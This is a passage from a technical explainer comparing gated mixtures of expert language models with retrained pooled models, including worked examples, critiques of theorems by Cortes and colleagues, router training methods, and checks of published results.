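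With equal shares, the best pooled model is centred at 0 and has a divergence of 12.5 nats on each domain. A gate that gives each expert a weight of one half has a divergence of 0.69 nats. By the identity, the pooled model's 12.5 nats are the sum of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.69, and 11.81 from its poor fit to the mixture. Theorem D.1 gives a lower bound of −0.69 on the 11.81, which is too weak to show that the fit is poor.

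Unequal training shares make the pooled model less robust. If 90% of the training data come from the domain at 5, the best centre is 4, with a divergence of 0.5 nats on the common domain and 40.5 on the rare one. The average, weighted by the domains' shares, is 4.5 nats. If the proportions then reverse in use, the average rises to 36.5, whereas the equal-weight gate stays at 0.69. An oracle pooled model, retrained on exactly the test mixture, would return to 4.5, which is still worse than the gate.

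Cortes and colleagues give a more realistic example, a network that learns to translate English into both French and German. They expect that training it on an equal mixture of the two could make it confuse their vocabularies. A gate could use the instruction "Translate to French" to give full weight to the French expert. But the pooled model receives the same instruction, so it has the information it needs to keep the languages apart. If it still confuses them, the cause must be its capacity or its training.

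Experiments on translation support this explanation. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) trained networks of four sizes to translate between English and up to 15 other languages, with a tag to mark the target language. They measured interference by comparing each network's loss on one language pair with that of a same-sized network trained on that pair alone. When 15 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the training data, interference was severe in the networks with 11 million and 44 million parameters. There was none at 176 million parameters, and at about 705 million the multilingual network did significantly better than the one trained only on English–Spanish.

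The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the languages was the same for every network, so it can't explain why the interference disappeared. With the full Spanish dataset, adding Chinese had much the same effect as adding French, a close relative of Spanish. Interference depended on the size of the network relative to the data. A 176-million-parameter network with 15.2 million Spanish examples switched from interference to benefit at the same point as a 44-million-parameter network with 3.8 million.

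This is good evidence that limited capacity causes interference, at least in translation. The comparison even favours separate models, because each language pair has its own network, as large as the one that all the pairs share. But the largest network here is small by current standards, and the threshold for a general language model could be quite different.

### Conflicting gradients and poor optimisation

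Training can also fail when the model has enough capacity. A gradient gives the change to each parameter that would lower the loss. If two domains push a shared parameter in opposite directions, the changes partly cancel. Cortes and colleagues argue that the network then settles on a compromise that fits neither domain well. In their lay summary for ICML, they give this as the main explanation for the weakness of pooled models and do not mention the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

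Opposed gradients don't prove that anything has gone wrong. At the minimum of the pooled loss, the weighted gradients from the domains sum to zero, so with two domains they are either both zero or point in opposite directions, even for a perfect model of the mixture. Gradient conflict does harm if it slows training or leads to a poor solution. Theorem D.1 covers neither case, because it concerns the best model that the architecture allows.

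Cortes and colleagues designed an artificial task to produce as much conflict as possible between two domains. Each sequence has ten numbers from 0 to 99. The numbers go up by one in one domain and down by one in the other, wrapping around at the ends. They describe the gradients from the two domains as directly opposed at every number, but this is true only if the model looks at the current number alone. Given only 41, the next number could be 40 or 42, but after 40 and then 41 it has to be 42.

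On an even mixture, the losses of two idealised models show how much the context is worth.

| Position in the sequence | Loss using all earlier numbers (nats) | Loss using only the latest number (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| Second number | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Each of the other eight | 0 | 0.69 |
| Whole sequence | 5.30 | 10.84 |

The 0.69 nats on the second number are the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which no correctly normalised model can avoid on this mixture. The further 5.55 nats come from ignoring the context. A pooled model that behaves like the right-hand column either has too little capacity or hasn't learned to compare neighbouring numbers. Both are plausible, because the pooled networks had one layer, embeddings of 16 or 20 dimensions, and 800 training steps.

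Cortes and colleagues also tested oracle pooled models on this task. The loss was highest when the two domains had similar shares, and they take this hump in the loss curve as a sign of destructive interference. But a perfect model's curve would also have a hump, because its loss per sequence is log 100 plus the entropy of the mixture weights, which peaks at equal shares. Only a hump higher than 0.069 nats per token would point to interference.

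Some apparent interference comes from badly chosen training proportions. Shaham and colleagues sampled each language pair in proportion to its number of examples raised to the power 1/T, where a higher T gives small datasets a larger share. Earlier work had mostly used T = 5, but for the two larger networks, T = 1 or 2 was often better, both for languages with a lot of data and for those with little. Shaham and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of severe interference resulted from poor settings like this one. Outperforming a pooled model with untuned proportions therefore doesn't show that a gate is better than retraining.

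### Limited data

Pooling also helps when data are scarce, because each domain can help the model learn the others. In experiments by Shaham and colleagues, the largest network's loss on English–Spanish fell by over 10% when the other languages supplied 32 times as much data as Spanish. An expert trained only on Spanish doesn't get this gain, and adding a gate later can't provide it.

The Gaussian model shows the trade-off. Suppose the developer has *n* examples from each domain and has to estimate the centres, which are a distance *d* apart. An expert estimates its own centre from *n* examples, with an expected divergence of 1/(2n). The pooled model estimates one centre from all 2n examples, with an expected divergence of

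1/(4n) + d²/8.

Pooling halves the error due to chance but adds an error due to the difference between the domains. It is better than always using the right expert only if d² is less than 2/n. The centres must therefore be within 0.14 of each other with 100 examples per domain, and within 0.014 with 10,000. More data favour separate experts in this example because the pooled model has only one centre. A larger pooled model that could represent two centres would not have this disadvantage.

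Differences between experts can also make them harder to combine. Morrison and colleagues compared their system with BTX, an earlier method in which each expert is a fully independent network. They suggest that BTX experts can perform better individually but diverge more, which makes routing between them harder. Both methods join parts of the experts' networks, so the problem may not arise for a gate that only averages predictions. Even so, their suggestion weakens the general claim that more diversity makes a modular system better.

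### When no expert has the skill

Cortes and colleagues also describe a case in which retraining should do better. One expert has learned from texts about cats and the other from texts about dogs, but the pooled data also include articles that compare the two animals. A model retrained on the pooled data can learn how such comparisons work, but the gate has no expert trained on them.

For example, if the next word in a comparison is "whereas" 5% of the time, but the cat expert gives it a probability of 0.001 and the dog expert 0.002, no gate can raise its probability above 0.002. Each time the word occurs, the gated model's loss is at least 3.2 nats higher than that of a model that has learned the right probability.

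The pooled model wins in this example because it has seen a third kind of text, the comparison articles. Cortes and colleagues suggest that shuffling the data could introduce these articles, but shuffling whole documents only reorders them, so the mixture contains comparisons only if the cat texts or the dog texts already did. A developer with access to the comparison articles could train a third expert on them, which would remove much of the pooled model's advantage.

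If neither system was trained on comparisons of cats and dogs, the shift is to an unseen domain, and the theory favours neither system. A causal router could switch between the cat and dog experts within a sentence. A pooled model might combine what it has learned about the two animals in a way that neither expert can, but no theorem here shows that it would.

### Families where gating equals retraining

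Theorem 3.4 is the basis for a claim that gating is safe. For what they call linear families of models, Cortes and colleagues state that the best pooled model is exactly the weighted average of the best experts:

π\*(p_λ) = Σ_k λ_k π\*(p_k),

where π\*(p) is the member of the family with the lowest divergence from p. Retraining on a known mixture would then bring no improvement over a gate with constant weights λ. They say that linear families include the exponential families, a large class that contains the Gaussians.

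The unit-variance Gaussians centred at −5 and 5 are a counterexample. They belong to an exponential family, but the best pooled model for equal shares has a single peak at 0, while the average of the two experts has peaks at −5 and 5. Averaging the experts' centres does give the pooled model's centre, 0.

The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem for KL divergences, which holds for exponential families. It also assumes that an average of models in the family belongs to the family, which is false for Gaussians. Few families have both properties. Nagaoka (2017), in *Information-geometrical characterization of statistical models which are statistically equivalent to probability simplexes*, identified all the smooth families that do, for distributions that give every outcome in a finite set a positive probability. Every such family consists of mixtures of fixed distributions that don't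 overlap and together cover all the outcomes, so training can change only the share of each fixed distribution.

Nagaoka gives an example with three outcomes, where the first has probability λ and the other two split the rest equally. Suppose the first outcome makes up 70% of one domain and 20% of another. The best experts have λ = 0.7 and λ = 0.2, and on an equal mixture the best pooled model has λ = 0.45, exactly their average. Theorem 3.4 is correct in this case and for the family of all possible distributions, in which every expert and pooled model is perfect. Neither case resembles a neural language model, which learns far more than the shares of fixed components but can't represent every distribution.

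Outside these families, either option can win. Gating wins easily with the Gaussians at −5 and 5. Retraining wins when the two domains are the positive and negative halves of a single Gaussian centred at 0. The pooled model fits perfectly, because the halves together form the original Gaussian. The best unit-variance experts are centred at −0.80 and 0.80, and both give a density of 0.29 at zero, where the true density is 0.40. No gate can correct this, because both densities are too low. With equal constant weights, the gated model's divergence is about 0.06 nats. A developer who splits one coherent body of data into artificial domains could therefore do worse with gating than with retraining, even when the models are very simple.

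### How much data the gate needs

Cortes and colleagues also claim a statistical advantage, on the grounds that a gate with few parameters should need fewer examples than a large network. Their Theorem 3.5 limits how much worse the gated model's loss can be on new data than on the training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all gates and all mixtures, the difference is at most

2√2 C e^M R_m + M √[log(p/δ) / (2m)].

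Here *m* is the number of examples per domain. *R_m* is the Rademacher complexity of the gates, which measures how well they can fit random noise and is small for simple gates. *M* is an upper bound on the negative log-probability any expert gives to any text. *C* is the largest length of the vector of expert probabilities for a single text, which Cortes and colleagues put at about 1 for specialised experts.

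With M = 640, three domains, 80,000 sequences per domain and δ = 0.05, the second term is a reasonable 3.2 nats per sequence, or 0.025 nats per token. The first term makes the bound useless on real text, because M covers a whole sequence and e^M is about 10^278. Even so, Cortes and colleagues note that language models satisfy the assumption of a finite M, since they normally give every token some probability.

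C is much less than 1 for long texts because any particular text has a tiny probability, and this offsets part of e^M. But if the most likely text has a loss of 100 nats and the least likely has 640, their product is still about e^540.

A small change to the gate would give a much better bound. If each of three experts always gets a weight of at least 1%, no expert's probability can be more than 100 times the gated probability, so 100 can replace the factor C e^M. The right expert can still have a weight of 0.98, so the minimum weights add at most 0.02 nats per text to the loss.

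The experiments also don't meet one of the theorem's conditions. The proof treats the experts as fixed in advance, so the gate's training sample has to be independent of the experts' training data, but Cortes and colleagues used the same data for both. If an expert has partly memorised those data, its loss on them is misleadingly low, and the gate may learn to give it too much weight. Holding back some data from each domain for the gate would avoid this.

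The comparison with retraining also leaves out the data needed to train the experts. Morrison and colleagues needed only a small sample to train their router, but their experts had already learned from the full datasets. Training only a gate may save a great deal of data if a developer already has good experts, but otherwise the developer has to train every expert first. Theorem 3.5 doesn't show that the experts and gate together need fewer examples than a pooled model.

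## Preparing the experts and training the gate

The theorems about gates assume that the experts already exist. In practice, a developer has to train them first, and the training method limits how they can be combined later.

### Training the experts

Experts can start from a common model or from separate ones. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) first train one seed model on varied text, then copy it and continue training each copy on a single domain. The copies share no parameters after that, but the developer doesn't have to teach each one general knowledge of language from scratch. In the main experiments, the seed phase took half of the training compute.

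If the gate will combine only predictions, the experts don't need to start from the same model. To mix predictions word by word, they only need the same vocabulary, so that each position in their outputs refers to the same token. Combining their internal layers requires matching shapes and, in practice, a common starting model. Li and colleagues found that the seed phase was important for averaging parameters, but that averaging predictions worked about equally well with a wide range of seed models. Kumaresan (2026), in *KALAVAI*, combines outputs but still recommends starting from a shared checkpoint (a saved version of a model), because his gate separated the domains less clearly without one.

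Training a model to specialise in one domain can make it worse at others. For the BTX method mentioned above, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024, *Branch-Train-MiX*) trained a copy of Llama-2 7B on 210 billion tokens of mostly code. Its score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 12.8 to 31.7, but its score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 58.5 to 29.9. This loss matters less if the gate can use another expert for trivia, so they kept the original Llama-2 as an additional, generalist expert.

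Longer training can also make experts harder to merge. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that language experts improved from 78.2% to 81.9% accuracy between 256 and 2,048 training steps, while accuracy after merging their parameters fell by at least 2.4 points with every method. Long training is therefore a risk if some layers will be averaged. The result doesn't apply directly to a gate that combines predictions, although Kumaresan also saw smaller gains after very long training.

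A developer can limit divergence by freezing some layers at their starting values in every expert. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained only the feed-forward blocks, but Morrison and colleagues had to unfreeze more of the network for reinforcement learning. Kumaresan froze the first four of 24 layers in some experiments and got poor results from low-rank adapters, which train only a small correction to each weight matrix.

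Freezing the early layers also saves a little computation. If the input embeddings are frozen too, those layers give identical outputs in every expert and need to run only once. Three 24-layer experts that share their first four layers then take 4 + 3 × 20 = 64 layer evaluations per token instead of 72.

### Combining probabilities, logits or layers

The gated model defined earlier averages the experts' probabilities. Kumaresan instead averages their logits, the raw scores that a network produces before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. With weights g_k, this gives each token a probability proportional to

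π_1(token)^(g_1) × π_2(token)^(g_2) × … × π_p(token)^(g_p).

The two methods can give very different results. Suppose the only possible tokens are "yes" and "no", the gate gives two experts equal weight, and the correct token is "yes".

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expert 2 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 9.21 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0.70 |
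| Average of logits | 0.09 | 0.91 | 2.40 |

Averaging probabilities gives a true mixture, the same distribution as tossing a coin to pick an expert and then drawing a token from it. Its loss can exceed expert 1's by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Averaging logits puts no such limit on the loss. As expert 2's probability for "yes" approaches zero, the combined probability does too, so one badly mistaken expert can rule out the right answer. The result is still a valid distribution, but the guarantees for gated mixtures don't apply to it.

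When there are more than two tokens, averaging logits has the advantage that it can give a token a higher probability than either expert does. If one expert gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the other gives them 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, averaging the logits raises the first token to 0.71, while any average of the probabilities leaves it at 0.49. In Kumaresan's main experiments, the gate gave over 99.9% of the weight to one expert, so the choice of averaging method made little difference. It should matter more on unfamiliar text, where a gate is more likely to divide its weight.

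Cortes and colleagues mix "in log space" because the probability of a long text can be below 10^−100, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. They calculate log Σ_k exp(log g_k + log π_k), which is just the logarithm of the averaged probability. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) uses the same formula to combine a language model with two memory modules.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues combine the experts inside one network. In each layer, they replace the single feed-forward block with a weighted sum of the experts' blocks,

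FF(x) = Σ_k g_k(Wx) FF_k(x),

where x is the vector at one position in the text and W is that layer's own gate matrix. They average the attention blocks and all other parameters. Since later layers transform the blended vector in nonlinear ways, the final prediction is not an average of the experts' predictions and may be better or worse than all of them.

The experts were not trained with the averaged attention blocks, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues train the combined network on another 80 billion tokens from all the domains. In a shorter test, freezing the feed-forward blocks during this stage barely changed the average score, which was 34.7 with freezing and 34.6 without. But the attention blocks still changed in both versions, so this method is partly gating and partly retraining.

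### The Bayes posterior as a gate

The word-by-word form of a constant gate, described earlier, needs no training. By Bayes' rule, it gives expert k the weight

g_t(k) = w_k π_k(x_<t) / Σ_j w_j π_j(x_<t),

where x_<t is the text before word t and w_k is the expert's prior weight.

Suppose the prior weights are 0.45 for prose, 0.10 for code and 0.45 for web text, and a database query begins with "select name". The prose, code and web experts assign probabilities of 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.0002 to "select", then 0.001, 0.02 and 0.002 to "name".

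| Text so far | Prose weight | Code weight | Web weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "select" | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| "select name" | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

In the first update, the code expert's weight before rescaling is 0.10 × 0.002 = 0.0002, out of a total of 0.000335 for the three experts, so its rescaled weight is about 0.60. Two words are enough to outweigh a prior that favoured the other domains.

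Li and colleagues estimate the prior as a weighted average of the posteriors from 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens. According to their formula, each sequence has 0.3 times the weight of the one before it, so the first three sequences determine about 97% of the prior. This makes the estimate noisy, but the noise hardly matters on long texts.

The posterior adapts slowly when a text changes domain. If the prose expert's loss is one nat per token lower than the code expert's for 1,000 tokens, the code expert's loss has to be lower by the same margin for another 1,000 before their weights are equal again. Restarting the calculation every 200 tokens would shorten the delay. With three experts, each restart adds at most log 3 nats to the loss, or 0.0055 nats per token.

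### Gates with trained parameters

A trained gate can respond to a change of domain immediately, because it looks for features of the text itself. It computes a score for each expert, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If the system averages probabilities, the gradient of the loss with respect to expert k's score is

g_k − g_k π_k(x_t) / Σ_j g_j π_j(x_t).

The second term is the posterior probability that expert k produced the word that came next. Suppose two experts have equal weights and give that word probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. Their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, so the gradients are −0.25 and +0.25, and a training step raises the first expert's score and lowers the second's. When all the experts give the word the same probability, the gradient is zero, so the gate learns only from words for which the experts' probabilities differ.

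Kumaresan uses a single linear layer as the gate. Its input is the average of the experts' final hidden states, the vectors from which they predict the next word. For three experts with 1,024-dimensional hidden states, the gate has only 3,072 parameters. He trains it for 500 steps on a small sample from all the domains.

Even a gate this small can fail. In one of three runs with experts for Tamil, Yoruba, Welsh and code, the gate gave the Tamil expert 99.84% of the weight on Yoruba text. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, was 41.5 on Yoruba, compared with 7.7 in the other runs. Kumaresan attributes the failure to the tokenizer, which breaks both languages into bytes and so gives them similar hidden states. But the experts' predictions were very different. A perplexity ratio of 41.5 to 7.7 is a gap of 1.68 nats per token, so after ten typical tokens a Bayes posterior with equal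 priors would favour the Yoruba expert by about 20 million to one. Comparing a trained gate's weights with the posterior on each domain would catch this kind of failure with little computation.

The gate in *Mixture-of-Memories* uses four features that depend little on topic: the entropy of the base model's prediction, the gap between its two most likely tokens, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its prediction and that of each of two memory modules. The paper leaves a third, editable memory out of the gate because that memory may be empty during training, in which case the gate would learn to ignore it. A gate could also learn to ignore any other expert that is unfinished when the developer trains the gate.

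In Sukhbaatar and colleagues' system, each layer has its own gate, which normally picks the two highest-scoring experts for every token. An expert that the gate never picks gets no training signal, so it can stay unused for good. To prevent this, they add a load-balancing penalty for uneven use,

α p Σ_k u_k s_k,

where u_k is the average weight expert k receives, s_k is its average softmax weight before the gate discards the lower-scoring experts, and α sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the gates almost ignored the code expert. With it, the HumanEval score rose from 19.5 to 27.4, but the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 34.6 to 29.8. Equal use is a crude target, since it takes no account of which expert predicts best.

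Running only a few experts also means that training provides no information about the alternatives, because the loss depends only on the experts that ran. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) examined this in four jointly trained mixture-of-experts models. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, the models often contained routes that had a lower loss and used the same amount of compute, but their routers did not select them. Retraining only the last layer's router changed two models' results on mathematics competitions. Running every expert during training avoids this problem.

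All these trained gates need text from every domain in one place. Shi and colleagues designed a gate for data owners who can't share their text. Each owner passes a sample of documents through an existing embedding model, which turns each document into a vector. The average,

r_k = (1/|S_k|) Σ_{d in S_k} E(d),

where S_k is the sample and E(d) is the vector for document d, becomes the starting value of expert k's row in the gate matrix. The expert's score for a token vector x is the dot product r_k · x. The owner then tunes r_k while training the expert alongside a frozen public model.

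This procedure compares each expert only with the public model, not with the other experts. If each of seven experts wrongly outscored the public model on 10% of general text, and their errors were independent, at least one would do so on 52% of it (1 − 0.9^7). Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative bias to each expert's score, so an expert must beat the public model by a margin. If the owners agree, the gate can also be tuned on public documents that resemble their private data.

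### The robust primal-dual algorithm

Most of these methods minimise the average loss on the gate's training sample, so the result depends on the proportions of that sample. Cortes and colleagues train their gate for the worst mixture instead. The gate is a small transformer that reads the complete text, averages the vectors from all positions, and converts this average into one weight per expert. Training is a game over the quantity

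Σ_k λ_k ℓ_k + μ (Z − 1),

where ℓ_k is the gated model's loss on domain k and Z is the total probability that the model assigns to all texts. The adversary chooses the mixture weights λ. The multiplier μ sets the penalty for letting Z depart from one. Each training step has six parts:

1. Draw the same number of texts from every domain.
2. Run the gate and all the experts on these texts, and compute each domain's loss.
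3. Estimate Z as the average of π_g(x)/q(x), where q is the equal-weight average of the experts. Smooth the result by combining 10% of the new estimate with 90% of the running one.
4. Multiply each λ_k by exp(η_λ ℓ_k), then rescale the weights to sum to one. This raises the weight of domains with high losses.
5. Add η_μ (Z − 1) to μ, so that the penalty grows while the total is too high and shrinks while it is too low.
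6. Adjust the gate's parameters to lower the weighted loss plus the penalty.

The constants η_λ and η_μ control how fast the weights and the penalty change. In the smaller experiment on real text, η_λ was 0.05. Suppose the losses are 5.0 nats per token on prose, 4.7 on code and 5.4 on web text, and the adversary starts with equal weights. It multiplies the weights by e^0.25 = 1.284, e^0.235 = 1.265 and e^0.27 = 1.310, and then rescales them. The new weights appear below, next to the weights that result when the same losses are measured over complete texts of 128 tokens.

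| Domain | Loss per token | Old weight | New weight, using loss per token | New weight, using loss per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5.0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.07 |
| Code | 4.7 | 0.333 | 0.328 | 0.01 |
| Web text | 5.4 | 0.333 | 0.339 | 0.92 |

Cortes and colleagues define the loss per text in their pseudocode but report their results per token. Anyone reusing their step size should check the unit, because here it determines whether the adversary shifts its weights slightly or puts nearly all the weight on one domain in a single step.

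The adversary also responds to the raw loss, whereas the theory uses the KL divergence. The two rules are equivalent on the training samples because each sample has 80,000 different sequences, so the entropies are equal and cancel when the weights are rescaled. But the underlying domains can differ in how predictable they are. If web text is harder to predict than prose, its weight rises even when the gate handles it as well as possible.

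That weight can keep rising, because the gate can't improve a frozen expert. If the loss on web text stays 0.4 nats per token above the loss on prose for 500 steps, the ratio of the web weight to the prose weight grows by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. The gate would then learn almost nothing from prose until its loss on prose had risen close to its loss on web text. Subtracting the loss of each domain's own expert would give the adversary a fairer target, much like the comparison Dann and colleagues used for their router.

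The penalty on Z keeps a whole-text gate from always giving the right expert full weight. If only one expert gives any probability to a text, π_g(x)/q(x) is *p* times the gate's weight on that expert. With three such domains, a gate that gives the right expert a weight of 0.9 has a Z of 2.7, and μ rises until the average weight on the right expert falls to one third.

Cortes and colleagues report that μ rose early in training and then settled. They attribute this to an initial Z of about 1/*p*, but a Z below one would lower μ, and a gate that starts with equal weights has a Z of exactly one. The rise makes more sense if the gate was learning to favour the right experts and pushing Z above one.

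Cortes and colleagues prove that the error of the gate averaged over *T* steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof treats the weights for each text as numbers that can change independently, so the problem is convex and has no local minima to get stuck in. It does not cover a neural gate, whose weights for all texts depend on the same parameters. They acknowledge this and rely on their experiments, in which training was stable. On the task with numbers counting up or down, the adversary settled at a weight of about half for each domain, but this was an easy test because the two domains are mirror images.

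The adversary's final weights may be useful even to a developer who chooses retraining. Cortes and colleagues suggest using them to set each dataset's share of the training data for a pooled model, instead of using equal shares or shares based on dataset size.

### Generating text from a whole-text gate

A system with a whole-text gate can't generate text token by token, because the gate's weights depend on tokens still to come. To find the probability of a first token, the system would have to add up the probabilities of all texts that begin with it, each computed with its own gate weights. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a length of 128 tokens, there are 50,000^127 such texts.

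Rejection sampling, the exact workaround mentioned earlier, avoids the sum. The system keeps a candidate text x from a randomly chosen expert with probability

Σ_k g(x,k) π_k(x) / Σ_k π_k(x).

For example, if the experts' probabilities for x are in the ratio 8 : 1 : 1 and the gate's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the system keeps x with probability (4 + 0.3 + 0.2)/10 = 0.45. The average probability over all candidates is 1/*p*, so the system needs about *p* candidates for each text it accepts. All *p* experts score every candidate, so an accepted text takes about *p*² expert runs, or 9 for three experts and 10,000 for 100.

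Cortes and colleagues also describe an approximate method that generates a fixed number of candidates, *N*, and picks one with probability proportional to π_g(x)/q(x). This takes about *Np* expert runs, and the approximation improves as *N* grows.

A constant gate needs neither method, because the system can choose one expert according to the gate's weights and use it to generate the whole text. This loses very little for long texts from distinct domains, where a constant gate's worst-case performance is already close to the best possible.

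### Distilling the gate into a causal router

To avoid sampling every time the system is used, Cortes and colleagues train the causal router to imitate the whole-text gate. They call this structural distillation, because the experts stay in place and only the gate changes. The developer generates a set of texts by rejection sampling, runs every expert on them once, and stores the probability that each expert gave to each actual next token. The router then learns to minimise

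−log Σ_k γ_k(x_<t) π_k(x_t | x_<t),

where γ_k is its weight on expert k. Since the expert probabilities are already stored, training the router requires no further expert runs. On the counting task, a router trained on 5,000 generated sequences performed almost as well as the original gate.

In some cases no router can match the whole-text gate exactly, although Cortes and colleagues argue that a good enough one always can. One counterexample uses two-letter texts, two experts, and a gate that gives full weight to one expert for each text.

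| Text | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert chosen by the gate | Gated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| AB | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| BA | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| BB | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 |

The gated probabilities sum to one, so this gate is allowed. The gated model starts a text with A 80% of the time, but each expert does so 50% of the time, and a causal router can't change that by averaging them. The router's KL divergence from the gated model is therefore at least 0.19 nats. The error in the proof is the assumption that the next letter follows the chosen expert's usual distribution, even though the gate's choice of expert depends on the letters still to come. The assumption holds for a constant gate, in which case the ideal causal router is the Bayes posterior.

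A developer could also skip the whole-text gate and train a causal router against the adversary directly. The router's probabilities sum to one automatically, so the multiplier and rejection sampling would be unnecessary.

### Running all the experts or only a few

Distillation removes the wasted candidates but not the computation needed to run all *p* experts for every token. Cortes and colleagues describe the causal router as generating text in constant time, which is true only if the system skips most of the experts.

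Sukhbaatar and colleagues measured the trade-off for their four-expert system, using the average score on five benchmarks after 40 billion tokens of combined training.

| Experts active per token | Parameters used per token | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7 billion | 35.3 |
| 2 | 11.1 billion | 35.9 |
| 4 | 19.7 billion | 37.3 |

The shared layers have about 2.4 billion parameters, and each expert adds about 4.3 billion. Four separate models would use about 26.8 billion. Running two experts uses 44% fewer parameters than running all four, but worsens the result by 1.4 points. With 80 billion tokens of training, the two-expert version also reached 37.3. Skipping experts doesn't save memory, since any of them may be needed for the next token.

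Morrison and colleagues found much less room to reduce the number of active experts. Their system scored 56.2 on mathematics with all five experts active and 55.1 with four, but only 19.5 with three. They reduced the number at inference, whereas Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each version with the number it would later use, which may explain part of the difference.

When a gate combines predictions, the amount of computation it can save depends on the inputs it uses to weight the experts. A gate based on domain embeddings can select experts before any of them runs. Kumaresan's linear gate takes the hidden states of all the experts as input, so every expert must run even when one receives all the weight. Computing a Bayes posterior also requires running every expert, but perhaps only at the start. Li and colleagues observed that the posterior usually concentrates on a few experts, even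 when many are available.

Suppose eight experts process a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer. Counting each token processed by each expert as one evaluation, running all eight throughout takes 8 × 1,200 = 9,600 evaluations. Running all eight on the first 50 tokens and only the leading expert after that takes 400 + 1,150 = 1,550, not far above the 1,200 for a single expert. If the text later changes domain, however, a dropped expert has to process the tokens it skipped before it can contribute.

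Even an expert with a very small weight can be worth keeping when the data shift. Suppose the gate gives 99% of its weight to an expert that assigns the next word a probability of 0.0001, and 1% to one that assigns it 0.9. The loss on that word is 4.7 nats with both experts and would rise to 9.2 if the second were removed.

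## Measuring robustness and setting up a fair comparison

A developer can find out how a gated system and a pooled model cope with mixture shift by measuring each one's loss on each domain. A fixed model's loss on a mixture is the weighted average of its losses on the domains, so these measurements determine its loss on every mixture.

### Finding the mixture where the better system changes

Suppose model A has a loss of 2.0 on one domain and 3.0 on another, while model B has losses of 2.4 and 2.5. If the second domain makes up a share *s* of the data, A's loss is 2.0 + 1.0*s* and B's is 2.4 + 0.1*s*. The losses are equal at *s* = 0.4/0.9, or about 44%, and A is better only below that share. A test on equal shares would put B slightly ahead, at 2.45 against 2.50, but would not show that a small drop in the second domain's share, from 50% to below 44%, reverses the ranking.

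The ranking of real systems can also change with the mixture. In Kumaresan's experiment with code, science and fiction, the published domain losses imply that, if code and science share the rest of the data equally, the pooled model has a lower loss than the gated system once fiction exceeds about 38%. When one system has the lower loss on every domain, it has the lower loss on every mixture.

For a fixed model, the worst loss over all mixtures of domains equals the worst loss on a single domain, because a mixture's loss is a weighted average of the domain losses and can't exceed the largest of them.

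The mixture weights have to use the same unit as the loss. If half the documents are code files of 900 tokens and half are prose articles of 300, code supplies 75% of the tokens. With a per-token loss of 1.5 on code and 3.0 on prose, the loss on this mixture is 1.88, whereas weighting by documents would give 2.25. Token and sequence weights are the same when all sequences have the same length. The mixture loss is linear in the weights only if the model stays fixed, so linearity fails for a gate that re-estimates its prior weights on each test mixture.

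### Checking a published table

Linearity allows a quick check of published results. Cortes and colleagues evaluated their small gated system and pooled model on seven mixtures of Wikipedia, code and web text. Six of the mixtures form three pairs, and each pair averages to equal shares. Since every sequence has 128 tokens, the average loss over each pair should match the loss on equal shares.

| Mixtures (Wikipedia, code, web) | Pooled model | Gated system | Difference |
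|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, measured directly | 5.133 | 4.994 | 0.139 |
| Average of (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 5.134 | 4.994 | 0.140 |
| Average of (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) | 5.277 | 5.128 | 0.149 |
| Average of (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) | 5.289 | 5.149 | 0.140 |

The first pair passes, but the other two are 0.13 to 0.16 nats too high for both models. In the last pair, the standard deviations between training runs are at most 0.02, so chance differences in training can't explain the discrepancy. All four mixtures in the failing pairs have a code share other than one third. The choice of data also matters most for code, where the expert's loss had a standard deviation of 0.788 across data splits, compared with 0.006 for the web expert. The most likely explanation is that those four mixtures used different code files.

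The differences between the models agree to within 0.01, so the comparison is still valid even though losses can't be compared across mixtures. A linear fit to all seven differences gives the gated system a lead of about 0.25 nats per token on pure Wikipedia, 0.17 on pure web text and almost zero on pure code. These are extrapolations, since no tested mixture had more than half its data from one domain.

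### Why the oracle curve bends

Because the developer retrains an oracle pooled model for every mixture, its loss doesn't follow a straight line. Each model that training could produce has its own line, and the best achievable loss on a mixture is the lowest of those lines. The minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave, so the curve lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints.

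An arch shows that no single model is best on both domains, but it doesn't show why. The arch in Cortes and colleagues' counting experiment isn't proof of interference, because even perfect models produce one. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) proves the general result for models that can represent any function. Their best achievable loss is the entropy of the answer given the input, which is concave in the mixture weights.

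A sagging curve, by contrast, is a sign of poor training or noise. If the oracle for an even mixture has a lower loss than the average of the two single-domain oracles, it must beat at least one of them on that oracle's own domain.

### Choosing a measure

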